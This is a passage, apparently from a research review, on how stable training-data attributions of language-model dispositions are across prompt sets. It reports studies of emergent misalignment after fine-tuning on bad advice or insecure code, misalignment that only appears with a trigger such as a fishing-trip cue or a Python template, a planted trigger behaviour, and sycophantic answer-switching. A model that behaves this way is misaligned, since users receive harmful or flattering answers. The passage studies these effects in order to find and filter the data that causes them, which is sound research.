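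Paraphrasing can also change the results substantially. In *AfriSyCo*, a user responds to a correct answer by naming a wrong one, either as a possibility or as the correct answer. Models switched to the wrong answer more often when the user said it was correct, by 30.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 42.5 points with one set of phrases ("Candidate answer" against "Correct answer"), 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. For Qwen3-8B in Twi, paraphrasing one message cut the switching rate from 70.8 to 4.2 per cent.

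When Awuni and colleagues resampled only the questions, the confidence interval for the average was 28.4 to 32.3 points. When they also resampled the three sets of phrases, it widened to 20.7 to 42.0 points. Three sets are too few for a precise interval, but the narrower one clearly omits a large amount of variation from wording.

A change as large as the one in Twi would alter an attribution in two ways. First, the model would mostly resist the user instead of giving in, and different documents might well be responsible for that behaviour. Second, many prompts would stop contributing. Suppose a judge marks only whether each of ten sampled completions gave in, and every prompt has the average rate of giving in. At 70.8 per cent, all ten completions would get the same mark on about 3 per cent of prompts. At 4.2 per cent, all ten would get the same mark on about 65 per cent of prompts, and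 each of those prompts would add only zeros to the score matrix.

A rewording test should report how often the behaviour occurs under each wording, alongside the agreement between rankings. If the rankings disagree and the rate changed, both rankings may be correct, each for its own wording. If the rate stayed the same, the disagreement is more likely to come from instability in the attribution, though the model could still have produced the behaviour in a different way.

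### Attributing to an internal direction

Some researchers try to make attributions depend less on particular texts by attributing something inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trait such as sycophancy often corresponds roughly to a direction v in the space of these activations. Researchers can find v by comparing activations on texts that show the trait with activations on texts that don't.

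In Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues replace the usual behaviour measure with the strength of that direction at one layer:

f(x) = vᵀa(x)

Here x is a test text and a(x) is its activations. The rest of the influence formula is unchanged. Because the direction is the same for every test text, incidental mentions of privacy law, for example, should affect the score less.

To test Concept Influence, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong maths. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced both malicious and sycophantic behaviour more than filtering with ordinary influence functions.

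The method still depends on prompts in several ways. The gradient of f is J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) describes how the activations for x respond to changes in the parameters, so it depends on the wording of x. The test texts are the model's own responses to evaluation prompts, and the method averages over only those that show the trait most strongly. The main results use five responses, which come from at most five prompts. Using one response instead of five made little difference to the retraining results, but that doesn't show that the rankings agreed.

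A simpler variant, the vector filter, scores each training example by how strongly it activates the direction, without using test prompts. Rewording those prompts therefore can't change its ranking, though changing the examples used to find v could. The filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. On a real collection of assistant conversations, training on the 5 per cent it rated safest matched the full dataset on instruction following and lowered the score for malicious behaviour from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. The filter did much worse when the training data had little in common with the trait, and it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

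In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used prompts only to choose which features to attribute. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many thousands of features, each active on a small range of texts. They compared aligned and misaligned versions of four models on 44 prompts and listed the 200 features whose activity rose most. From these and the features whose activity fell, they picked about 30 per model by hand and tested which could make an aligned model misbehave. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a chosen feature.

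The top documents often concerned fictional villains, domination and manipulation. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the rankings found relevant text. Training on human-written documents, even in question-and-answer form, didn't make the models coherently misaligned, but training on synthetic conversations based on the documents did. After this training, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent when the conversations were based on random documents. The web documents were a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, so these results are weaker evidence about causes than retraining without the documents would be.

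Rewording the 44 prompts can change the document ranking only if it leads the researcher to select a different feature, in which case the whole ranking might change. Wording can affect the selection because each feature's activity is averaged over the words of the prompts. To test this, one would reword the 44 prompts, repeat the selection and count how many of the chosen features remain among the top 200.

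### Rewordings or new prompts

Rewordings are easier to write than new prompts, so it's tempting to use them to enlarge a prompt set. With m prompts and r wordings of each, the noise variance from prompts and wording is

σ_p²/m + σ_w²/(mr)

Adding wordings reduces only the second term. The table compares several designs, again assuming variances of 1 for prompts and 0.5 for wording. It omits completion noise because that is the same in the first three designs, which all score 120 wordings.

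| Prompts | Wordings of each | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 0.0125 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.029 |
| 40 | unlimited | 0.025 |

Forty prompts worded three ways take as much scoring as 120 prompts worded once, but give more than twice the noise variance. Even with unlimited rewordings, the 40 prompts would give twice the noise variance of the 120. For a fixed number of scored wordings, using new prompts is always at least as good as rewording existing ones, whatever the variances between prompts and between wordings are. This is because the wording variance is divided by the total number of wordings in either case, while the prompt variance is divided by the number of prompts.

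With these variances, a second wording is worthwhile only if finding a new prompt takes more than four times the resources needed to score another wording, and a third only if it takes more than 12 times. This will be rare with influence functions because scoring takes so much compute. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one query.

It takes less work to reword only a random subset of the prompts, use it to estimate how much wording matters, and use the rest of the budget for new questions. If the wording variance is large, the researcher can also spread each prompt's completions over several phrasings. For example, with 120 prompts and ten completions per prompt, the researcher could sample two completions from each of five wordings instead of all ten from one. With the variances above, this reduces the noise from prompts and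 wording from 0.0125 to 0.0092 without any more completions. The drawbacks are that someone has to check 480 rewordings, and that weights based on two grades per wording are noisier than weights based on ten.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) offers some support for this from another task. The study used Gemma 3 27B to grade 2,780 journal articles and compared the grades with an expert's. In 15 of 16 groups of prompts, the mean of ten grades from a mixture of equivalent wordings matched the expert's ranking better than the mean of ten grades from a single wording did on average. The gains were mostly small, and grading an article is a much simpler measurement than attributing a disposition to training data.

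## Testing prompts from a different source

Resampling and rewording both start from prompts the researcher already has. If one person wrote all of them, they may share topics, a style and assumptions about how people talk to a model. Those shared features could affect the ranking of training documents, and neither test would reveal it. To check for this, the researcher has to rank the documents again with prompts from a different source.

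Many of the 44 misalignment questions are hurried messages from someone in trouble. Two concern scuba diving without training, and four concern a child who may have swallowed something harmful. None asks the model to summarise a document, review code or use software tools. A bootstrap sample can repeat or omit questions but can't add these missing tasks, so the bootstrap intervals describe only what would happen with more questions like these 44.

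Some behaviours appear only with a trigger that the usual questions lack, so resampling those questions will not reveal them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip.

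In the variance formulas, a single source adds a term that more prompts can't reduce. If σ_b² is the variance in documents' scores that is peculiar to a source, the noise variance of a disposition score based on m prompts from one source is

σ_b² + σ_e²/m

Going from 44 to 4,400 prompts by the same author shrinks only the second term.

### The test and its correction

The test compares agreement between two sources, A and B, with agreement within each:

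1. Collect a prompt set from each source and remove any prompts that appear in both.
2. Score every training document on both sets, with the same trained model, judge and number of completions. Retraining in between would confuse the result, since Paulo and colleagues found correlations of only 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model.
3. Estimate the reliability of each full set from random halves, using the Spearman-Brown formula. Call the results r_AA and r_BB.
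4. Correlate the disposition scores from A with those from B to get r_AB.
5. Correct for unreliability:

ρ = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB)

The correction works because the two sets have no prompts in common. Noise from choosing A's prompts is unrelated to noise from choosing B's, so it adds nothing to the covariance between the two sets of scores. But it inflates both variances, which makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. According to *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, the formula comes from work Spearman published in 1904 and 1910.

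Suppose the scores from A and B correlate at 0.45, and the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.60. Then

ρ = 0.45 / √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.67

Even with unlimited prompts from each source, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.67. A value near 1 means the disagreement comes from having too few prompts, whereas a value clearly below 1 means prompts from the two sources give high scores to different documents, and more prompts of either kind won't make the rankings match. The same observed correlation is compatible with either explanation.

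| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

*Correction for attenuation* points out that sampling error in the formula's three correlations can push the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction is also sensitive to the reliabilities. In the middle row, raising both by 0.1 would lower the result to 0.58, and lowering both by 0.1 would raise it to 0.79. The jackknife gives a rough margin of error here too. If either reliability is below about 0.5, it is usually better to collect more prompts before interpreting the result.

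A permutation test shows whether the sources differ without using the formula. The researcher pools the prompts from both sources, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and correlates the resulting scores. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher compares the observed r_AB with the shuffled correlations. If r_AB is lower than nearly all of them, the source matters. The corrected correlation estimates how much the sources differ.

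The formula doesn't apply to top-k lists. For these, one can split each source's prompts into halves of equal size, make a top-k list from each half, and count the documents shared by the two lists from A, by the two lists from B, and by one list from each source. If the lists from A share 30 of their 50 documents, the lists from B share 26, and a list from A and a list from B share 15, the source probably affects which documents rank highest.

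High agreement needs checking too, because some documents score highly whatever the prompts are. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs. Two prompt sources could similarly agree because of some property of the documents that is unrelated to the disposition, and a negative control would help to detect this.

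### Evidence from bad advice

The appendix of the bad-advice study comes closest to testing a disposition with prompts from a different source. Besides the career advice, Paulo and colleagues used equally large datasets of wrong advice on cars and education. Most experiments used OLMo 3 7B, and others covered ten models from the Qwen and Llama families.

To check the scores built from graded completions, they retrained the model on filtered data. They ran each filtering experiment with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. Removing a random fifth of the career conversations barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45 per cent. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. They also sorted the conversations into tenths by score and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training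 on a random tenth, training on the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom tenth lowered it by about 20.

Paulo and colleagues then repeated the exercise with scores based on 22, 36 or all 44 questions. In all three datasets, the misalignment rate after training on each tenth of the ranked data varied with that tenth's position in a very similar way, however many questions were used. They describe the rankings as robust to using fewer questions.

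This is good evidence that 22 questions can be enough to sort the training data usefully. It is weaker evidence about the rankings, because the sets of 22 and 36 questions are both subsets of the 44. Even if the scores were pure noise, scores from all 44 questions would correlate at about 0.71 with scores from the 22 and about 0.90 with scores from the 36.

Different lists can also produce similar retraining results. Suppose that two sets of scores each correlate at 0.7 with the documents' real effects, and that their errors are unrelated. If everything is normally distributed, the average real effect in each tenth of the ranking is the same for both sets, so retraining would produce matching curves. But the two sets would correlate at only 0.49 with each other and share about 32 per cent of their top tenth.

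The study found a similar pattern with a second method that uses none of the 44 questions. When the training data was sorted by how harmful WildGuard, a classifier, rated each conversation, misalignment rates also changed gradually from one tenth of the data to the next, though the slope was mostly flatter.

A second experiment comes closer to testing prompts from a different source. Paulo and colleagues computed separate scores from each of their three groups of questions, which covered everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. Scores from one group predicted which training data would cause misalignment on the other two. Scores from the matching group predicted this only slightly better.

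These groups share no questions, and their questions differ a lot, as with what religion the model would design and how to fix a roof safely. The transfer between them is probably the best evidence so far that an attribution for a disposition can be useful beyond the prompts that produced it.

The rankings may transfer because some conversations teach bad advice more effectively than others. Training on the lowest-scoring fifth also reduced the narrow habit of giving bad career advice, from about 95 per cent to slightly below 80. If the high-scoring conversations are mainly the ones the model learns most from, they would tend to rank high whichever group of questions is used. The rankings would then transfer well without being very specific to any kind of misalignment.

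Paulo and colleagues don't report how closely the three groups' rankings agree, but they could calculate it without retraining. They would need to correct for unreliability, because each group has only about 12 to 16 questions. If the 44 questions together had a reliability of 0.75 and the source made no difference, so that each group behaved like a random subset, scores from a group of 12 and a group of 16 would still correlate at only about 0.48.

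All the questions also come from two earlier papers on emergent misalignment, so the groups may share patterns of wording or topic that outside prompts lack. Agreement with other studies often has the same weakness. Vetter and colleagues, for example, credit their 44 prompts to one of those two papers. If their results matched those of the bad-advice study, that would support the methods but would be little evidence that the results hold for prompts from a new source.

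### Evidence from refusal

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compares rankings of training examples directly. The team attributed refusal in Llama 3.2 3B to 200 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. They drew three main prompt sets from one pool of 11,000 prompts.

| Prompt sets compared | Spearman correlation of influence scores |
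|---|---|
| 5,326 harmful prompts and 3,986 harmful prompts | 0.862 |
| Either harmful set and a mixture of 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts | 0.627 to 0.721 |

The first comparison, with the top-50 Jaccard index of 0.667, provides very little evidence of stability, although the paper calls its influence scores highly stable. It uses the two overlapping sets mentioned earlier, with the smaller contained in the larger. If the scores were plain averages, noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.87, almost exactly the reported value, and top-50 lists with about 37 examples in common, compared with the 40 that the team found.

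These reference values are only rough, because the score isn't a plain average over prompts. It multiplies the weights W of the refusal regression by the changes ΔW that one training step on example i would make to them, and adds up the products:

score(i) = Σⱼ ΔWⱼ(i) Wⱼ

Both factors depend on the whole prompt set, so the score from a combined set is not the average of the scores from its parts. The formulas for averages therefore don't strictly apply.

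The second comparison changes the prompts more, although these sets overlap too. The pool contains only 5,500 harmful prompts, so at least 2,326 of the 2,500 harmful prompts in the mixture must also be in the larger harmful set. If the attributions were plain averages of noise, this overlap would give a correlation of about 0.45. The observed correlations are well above that, which suggests that some real agreement remains when harmless prompts are added.

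Adding ordinary prompts also changes what the attribution measures. With harmful prompts only, scores for the two kinds of training example differed by just 0.08 to 0.25 standard deviations. With the mixture, they differed by 0.72. Scores from harmful prompts alone reflect what makes the model refuse some dangerous requests and answer others, while scores from the mixture also reflect how it tells dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Both rankings can be right because they describe different dispositions.

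The appendix also compares the regression weights from the three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. Their signs agreed between samples in 77 to 80 per cent of cases, but their order changed a lot, with a Jaccard index of 0.38 to 0.54 for the 20 largest weights. These figures are for the model's internal features. For the training examples, the paper reports only that the influence rankings degrade substantially at this sample size. Without a reliability estimate for those rankings, there is no way to correct the comparison between the harmful and mixed sets.

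The team could have tested a true change of source with the same pool. The pool's harmful prompts come from several benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench, WildJailbreak and Do-Not-Answer, which supplied 800. Ranking the 200 examples separately with each benchmark's prompts would show whether the choice of benchmark matters, although 800 prompts may be too few for this method.

### Which changes of source should matter most

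No study has compared many prompt sources for the same attribution. Research on when misaligned behaviour appears gives some guidance, since a prompt that never draws out the behaviour can't contribute much to an attribution of it.

Changing the task seems to matter more than changing the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread readily to other topics but less readily to other tasks. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. The team found the same pattern in an experiment with artificial data, where they controlled how similar the topics and tasks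 were.

Financial questions may therefore be a weak test of a ranking based on medical questions if both sets ask for advice. Switching from advice to summaries should be a harder test. By this standard, the transfer from everyday advice to questions about the model's worldview was a fairly demanding test, but Paulo and colleagues didn't try summaries, critiques or code.

Prompts for the same task and topic also differ in how much room they leave for a bad answer. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful reply, whereas a request to summarise a passage of mathematics hardly does. Askin and colleagues asked a language model to rate how much room each prompt left, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings tended to draw more misaligned answers. Two sources can therefore draw different numbers of misaligned answers because the prompts in one leave more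 room for them.

A prompt's closeness to the training data also predicts harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 without fine-tuning.

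The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Distance also did not predict the effects of paraphrasing, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. Distance is more useful for comparing whole sources, and researchers can compute it before fine-tuning the model.

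Cues from the training data can have an even larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt told it to answer inside a Python template.

An attribution based on the standard questions would still rank documents for this model. The judge would give nearly all the answers good grades, and the small differences between those grades would determine which documents came first. The ranking could look normal but have almost nothing to do with misalignment.

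Dubiński and colleagues also found that the effect of the same training data varied by question. With the Python template, the average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Past the peak, a larger share of insecure code makes the model safer on those questions, so an accurate attribution would give the code negative scores on them and positive scores on average.

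The difference between chat prompts and agent tasks may be similarly important. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on records of agents using software tools. Models with similar declines on four question benchmarks (hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness) differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Chat questions alone would have missed that difference, so the training data responsible for it may not rank highly in an attribution based on chat.

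A source of prompts that works for one dataset may not work for another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the question-to-question variation in how aligned its answers were after fine-tuning. Some of the remaining variation depended on the training data. So if a ranking of car advice holds up when the prompt source changes, that is only weak evidence that a ranking of insecure code would too.

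### Choosing the sources

The choice of prompt source should depend on how people will use the attribution. If a developer wants to remove data that makes a chatbot sycophantic, real user conversations are the most relevant second source. If the model will work as an agent, at least one source should consist of agent tasks.

Changing one factor at a time makes it easier to identify which one matters. For example, a second author can write prompts from the same list of topics and tasks to test the effect of authorship, or the same author can write prompts for a different task to test the effect of the task. If the second source differs in author, task, length and language, a low corrected correlation shows that at least one of these differences matters but doesn't identify which. If the budget is limited, the evidence above suggests changing the task first, then adding cues from the training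 data, then changing the topic.

Benchmarks often reuse prompts from each other, so two benchmarks with different names may share a source. The researcher should trace where the prompts came from and search for both exact and near copies. Prompts generated by two language models may also be less independent than they look if both models started from the same examples.

Each source should draw out the behaviour often enough to measure it, and the completions should come from the model's own answers, because artificial ones can mislead. In Nautiyal's experiment, the planted behaviour was producing an invented word after a trigger. When Nautiyal measured the gradient of that word where it appeared in the model's responses, it aligned with the behaviour in all three training runs, with cosines from 0.11 to 0.30. When Nautiyal instead placed the word at the start of a made-up reply, the cosines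 were between −0.11 and 0.00, and in one run the gradient clearly pointed the wrong way.

Two sources give only one corrected correlation, which may not be typical, while four give six and a better idea of the range. If the corrected correlations are all around 0.67, the Spearman-Brown formula can be applied to sources instead of prompts. With plenty of prompts from each source, the average over two sources would have a reliability of 0.80 for the wider population of sources, and the average over five would have 0.91. These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the sources are a random sample of those that matter, which is rarely true.

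### Separate or pooled rankings

If the corrected correlation is close to 1, pooling the sources makes sense because it gives a more reliable ranking. Pooling can also make sense when the sources disagree, if the mixture represents something real. For example, if 80 per cent of a model's traffic is chat and 20 per cent is coding, a developer who wants to reduce the total number of bad answers can weight the two sources by those shares.

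Without such a mixture, the weights are arbitrary. A plain average over 200 prompts from one source and 20 from another gives the first source 91 per cent of the weight. A source with larger gradients can also dominate the average, even when each source has the same number of prompts.

A pooled ranking can also hide the documents that matter most to each source. Suppose three documents have these average scores:

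| Document | Source A | Source B | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Z ranks first in the pooled list but in neither of the separate ones. A reader who could delete only one document might reasonably choose Z, but one trying to explain the behaviour in source A would want to read X first.

Separate rankings are better when the corrected correlation is clearly below 1 and no real mixture of prompts supplies the weights for pooling. They are also better when a failure is much more serious in one setting than in the other, such as when an agent can delete files but a chatbot can only recommend deleting them. The researcher should set the threshold for pooling before seeing the rankings. One possible rule is to pool only if the lower end of the margin of error for the corrected correlation is above 0.9. If the margin is too wide to tell,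 the rankings should stay separate until there are more prompts from each source.

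## Finding out why a ranking changed and whether it matters

Resampling, rewording or replacing the prompts shows how much a ranking changes, but not why. Two halves of a prompt set might produce different rankings because there are too few prompts, because the prompts measure two different behaviours, or because near-identical documents swap ranks. The first thing to check, though, is whether the ranking is specific to the disposition, because if it isn't, adding prompts will make it more stable but no more informative.

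### Documents that top every list

An influence score depends on the size of a document's gradient as well as its direction. Leaving H aside, suppose document X's gradient is ten times as long as document Y's, but its alignment with the behaviour gradient is only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for Y. X then scores 1.0 and Y scores 0.6. X will also rank high for any other behaviour with which it has a slight positive alignment.

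Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, gave an early demonstration with an image classifier. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the five training images with the most positive influence. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. Many of the most influential examples were mislabelled or unusual ones that the model fitted badly. Their remedy is to divide each score by the distance that the training example moves the parameters:

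s_rel(i, p) = s(i, p) / ‖H⁻¹∇Lᵢ‖

With relative influence, the lists contained about 26,430 different images. The divisor doesn't depend on the prompt, so a researcher can also divide finished disposition scores by it.

Correcting for size changes what the ranking measures, though. When Barshan and colleagues removed top-ranked examples from a digit classifier's training data and retrained it, the examples chosen by ordinary influence changed the model about ten times as much as those chosen by relative influence. Documents that top every list may therefore have real effects that are large but not specific. Dividing by size can also create the opposite problem. When Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, sentence fragments rose to the top.

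### Running a negative control

A negative control repeats the attribution with prompts for an unrelated behaviour. The control prompts should resemble the real ones in length and format, and their answers should be about as predictable to the model as the answers to the real prompts. For the misalignment questions, one could use other everyday questions and grade the answers for formality. The control behaviour has to vary between completions, because identical grades would produce only zeros.

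A control that needs less compute keeps the original prompts and completions but shuffles the grades among each prompt's ten completions. It requires a saved score for every completion, or about 2.6 million numbers for the career-advice data. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows how large a score each document gets when the grades carry no information. A document with a large gradient will often get a large positive or negative score, so the comparison should cover both ends of the ranking.

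*DeGMatch* gives an example from data selection. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 of about 94,000 worked maths solutions to train a model for a particular competition or exam. They did this for five targets, each with 50 sample problems and solutions. The table shows how much the selections for different targets overlapped and how well the trained models did on eight tests.

| Selection method | Mean Jaccard index between targets | Average test score |
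|---|---|---|
| Longest solutions, whatever the target | 1 | 58.7 |
| LESS | 0.64 | 57.0 |
| GIST | 0.52 | 58.0 |
| TSDS | 0.42 | – |
| RDS+ | 0.19 | 58.2 |
| DeGMatch | 0.15 | 60.7 |
| TAROT | 0.11 | 57.1 |
| Random | 0.056 | 55.0 |

LESS ranks examples by the cosine between gradients, and about 78 per cent of the solutions it chose were the same for any two targets. TAROT had the lowest overlap of the targeted methods but still did worse than simply taking the longest solutions, so low overlap doesn't show that a method selects well. Some overlap is legitimate because all five targets are maths.

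As a stricter control, the team replaced the samples for one target, the American competition AIME, with solutions to other maths problems of similar length and predictability, then ranked the same 30,000 candidates again by gradient cosine. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the original. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation for the similarity between rankings, because a cosine ignores it.

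Nearly all the gradients share a few directions, which seems to explain the high correlation with the control. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the average gradient and removed the 50 directions in which the gradients varied most, the correlation fell to 0.28. Removing 50 random directions instead left it at about 0.87. Adjusting statistically for the documents' length, predictability and gradient size lowered it only to between 0.70 and 0.79, so correcting for a few known properties may not be enough.

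A ranking can fail a negative control and still select useful training data. Removing the shared directions barely affected what the trained models could do. In a smaller experiment, average accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 34.0 to 34.8 per cent, a difference within sampling error.

The problem may also be milder for short documents. When randomly chosen samples replaced the real ones, rankings of long maths solutions correlated at 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.35 for ordinary instruction examples, whose typical response was 33 tokens (word fragments) long. The career-advice conversations are more like the instruction examples.

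To judge whether agreement with the control is too high, one can scale both sets of scores to the same variance, subtract the control scores and calculate the reliability of what remains. If the two sets share no prompts, have reliabilities R_T and R_C, and correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is

R_diff = ((R_T + R_C)/2 − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose both reliabilities are 0.9. If the correlation is 0.28, the difference has a reliability of 0.86, so the ranking contains plenty of repeatable information specific to the disposition. If the correlation is 0.86, the reliability of the difference is only 0.29, even though the original ranking would pass any split-half test.

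A researcher who studies several dispositions can test repeatability and specificity together. Lee and colleagues divided each target's 50 samples into groups of ten and ranked the candidates with each group. They then guessed which target each group came from by finding the target whose other groups gave the most similar rankings. They guessed correctly 56 per cent of the time with raw gradients and 71 per cent after removing the shared directions, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

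### Unstable rankings that are harmless

The first check on an unstable ranking is whether equivalent documents have merely swapped positions. If a web page appears in 20 slightly different copies and the cutoff falls among them, two prompt sets can select different copies of the same page. Counting shared pages rather than shared documents keeps the lists from looking different for this reason.

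The remedy is to group near-copies, or documents from the same source, and compare the rankings of the groups. The researcher should define the groups from the text or its origin before looking at the scores. A group's average score shows how influential its typical document is. Its total score estimates the effect of deleting the whole group, but tends to rank large groups higher.

Grouping has had modest effects in practice. *SCARV* (2026) tests it on small text classifiers whose training data included artificial near-copies. Rankings of the training examples from different random seeds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.788. Pulling each example's score towards a shared value for its group changed the correlation only to 0.786, while averaging the scores over five training runs raised it to 0.947.

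Grouping helped more when only one or two training runs were available, and when the duplicates occurred naturally. On a collection of question pairs, adding grouping to the median over training runs raised the correlation from 0.936 to 0.948. Stability remained high even when the groups were random or poor, so a stable result doesn't show that the groups are meaningful.

Broader groups gave a similar gain in *From Behavior to Provenance*, which attributes a model's behaviour to 5,000 artificial training tasks. Each task comes with a record of how a program generated it, for example with missing values or a misleading shortcut, and these features define the categories. For influence functions, the correlation between rankings from different seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for categories. (The introduction gives lower figures, 0.82 and 0.86.) The other three methods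 gained between 0.02 and 0.06. Ranking a handful of categories is an easier test than ranking 5,000 tasks, so the two correlations aren't fully comparable.

A comparison with random groups of the same sizes shows whether the grouping itself matters. Suppose differences between groups account for 20 per cent of the variance in document scores, real differences within groups for 30 per cent, and noise for 50 per cent. Single documents then have a reliability of 0.5. With ten documents per group, averaging leaves the first part alone and divides the other two by ten, which gives

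(0.20 + 0.03) / (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.05) = 0.82

Groups of randomly chosen documents would have a reliability of about 0.5, because averaging would shrink the real differences as much as the noise. This assumes the noise is independent between documents. Near-copies share most of their noise, so grouping them prevents meaningless swaps in the ranking but barely makes the scores more reliable.

### Different lists with the same effect

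Two lists can also have the same effect on the model without containing near-copies. K and Søgaard illustrate this with a classifier that separates two kinds of points with a line, whose position depends on two neighbouring points. Removing either point hardly moves the line, because the other remains, but removing both changes it completely. Two prompt sets might each lead to a different one of these points being picked out, and neither result would be wrong.

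The career-advice data contains a lot of this redundancy, so many lists of bad advice are interchangeable, but not all. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5 per cent of the conversations, about 295, could produce slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. However, different selections of that size led to misalignment rates from about 20 to 60 per cent.

Redundancy also means that the combined effect of several documents isn't the sum of their individual effects. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, removing the top 5 per cent of tasks and retraining lowered the model's average score on real datasets by 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and removing the top 10 per cent lowered it by 0.012. Random removals of the same sizes lowered it by 0.002 and 0.004. Removing the second 5 per cent seems to have had no further effect, although differences this small are hard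 to measure.

If retraining is practical, removing different sets of documents can show whether two lists, A and B, are interchangeable. The researcher removes list A, list B, only the documents in both, all the documents in either, or a random set for comparison, and retrains several times in each case.

- If removing the shared documents has the full effect, the rest of each list hardly matters.
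- If removing either list does little but removing both does a lot, the lists are substitutes.
- If neither list has a larger effect than random documents, there is no evidence that the attribution found the cause.

The tests after retraining should include other behaviours, because two lists could reduce sycophancy equally while one of them also damages the model's accuracy. Equal effects may be enough for a developer who is filtering data, but not for someone who wants to name a particular document, or its author, as the source of a behaviour.

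### Prompts that drive the result

If grouping doesn't explain the instability, a few prompts might. With a saved score matrix, leaving out prompt p takes one line of arithmetic:

S₋ₚ(i) = (m S(i) − s(i, p)) / (m − 1)

The researcher leaves out each prompt in turn and counts how many documents in the top-k list change. Some will change even if all the prompts are equally noisy, because leaving out one of m then typically moves a score by 1/√(m − 1) of its standard error, or about 15 per cent for 44 prompts. In the earlier example, where two independent prompt sets would disagree about 28 places in the list, leaving out one prompt would change only about three, so a prompt whose removal changes 15 needs a closer look.

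The earlier table of four documents and six prompts shows why the pattern of rank changes matters as well as their size. Document A ranks first with all six prompts. It drops to third without prompt 1, drops to second without prompt 3, and ties with B without prompt 5. It stays first when any one even-numbered prompt is left out. No single prompt is responsible for A's position, which depends on the odd-numbered prompts as a type.

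Similar prompts can hide each other's effect, as redundant documents do. If the four misalignment questions about a child who may have swallowed something harmful determine the top of the list, leaving out one changes little because the other three remain. The researcher should therefore also leave out all the prompts on a topic at once.

Leaving out a large topic would change the ranking even if the topic were irrelevant, because fewer prompts remain. Removing t of m prompts typically moves an attribution score by √(t/(m − t)) standard errors, which is about 0.76 for 16 prompts out of 44. The topic matters if leaving it out changes the ranking more than nearly all of many random removals of 16 prompts do.

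The closest precedent for a disposition is the test in which Paulo and colleagues used attribution scores from one group of misalignment questions at a time. They judged those scores by retraining, which doesn't show which documents changed rank.

A prompt may be influential because it has an unusually large gradient, a completion that the judge misgraded, or a topic that no other prompt covers. A grading error should be corrected, but otherwise the prompt should stay in the main analysis, with the result without it reported alongside. Deleting prompts until the halves agree would guarantee a stable ranking, but for a narrower disposition than the original.

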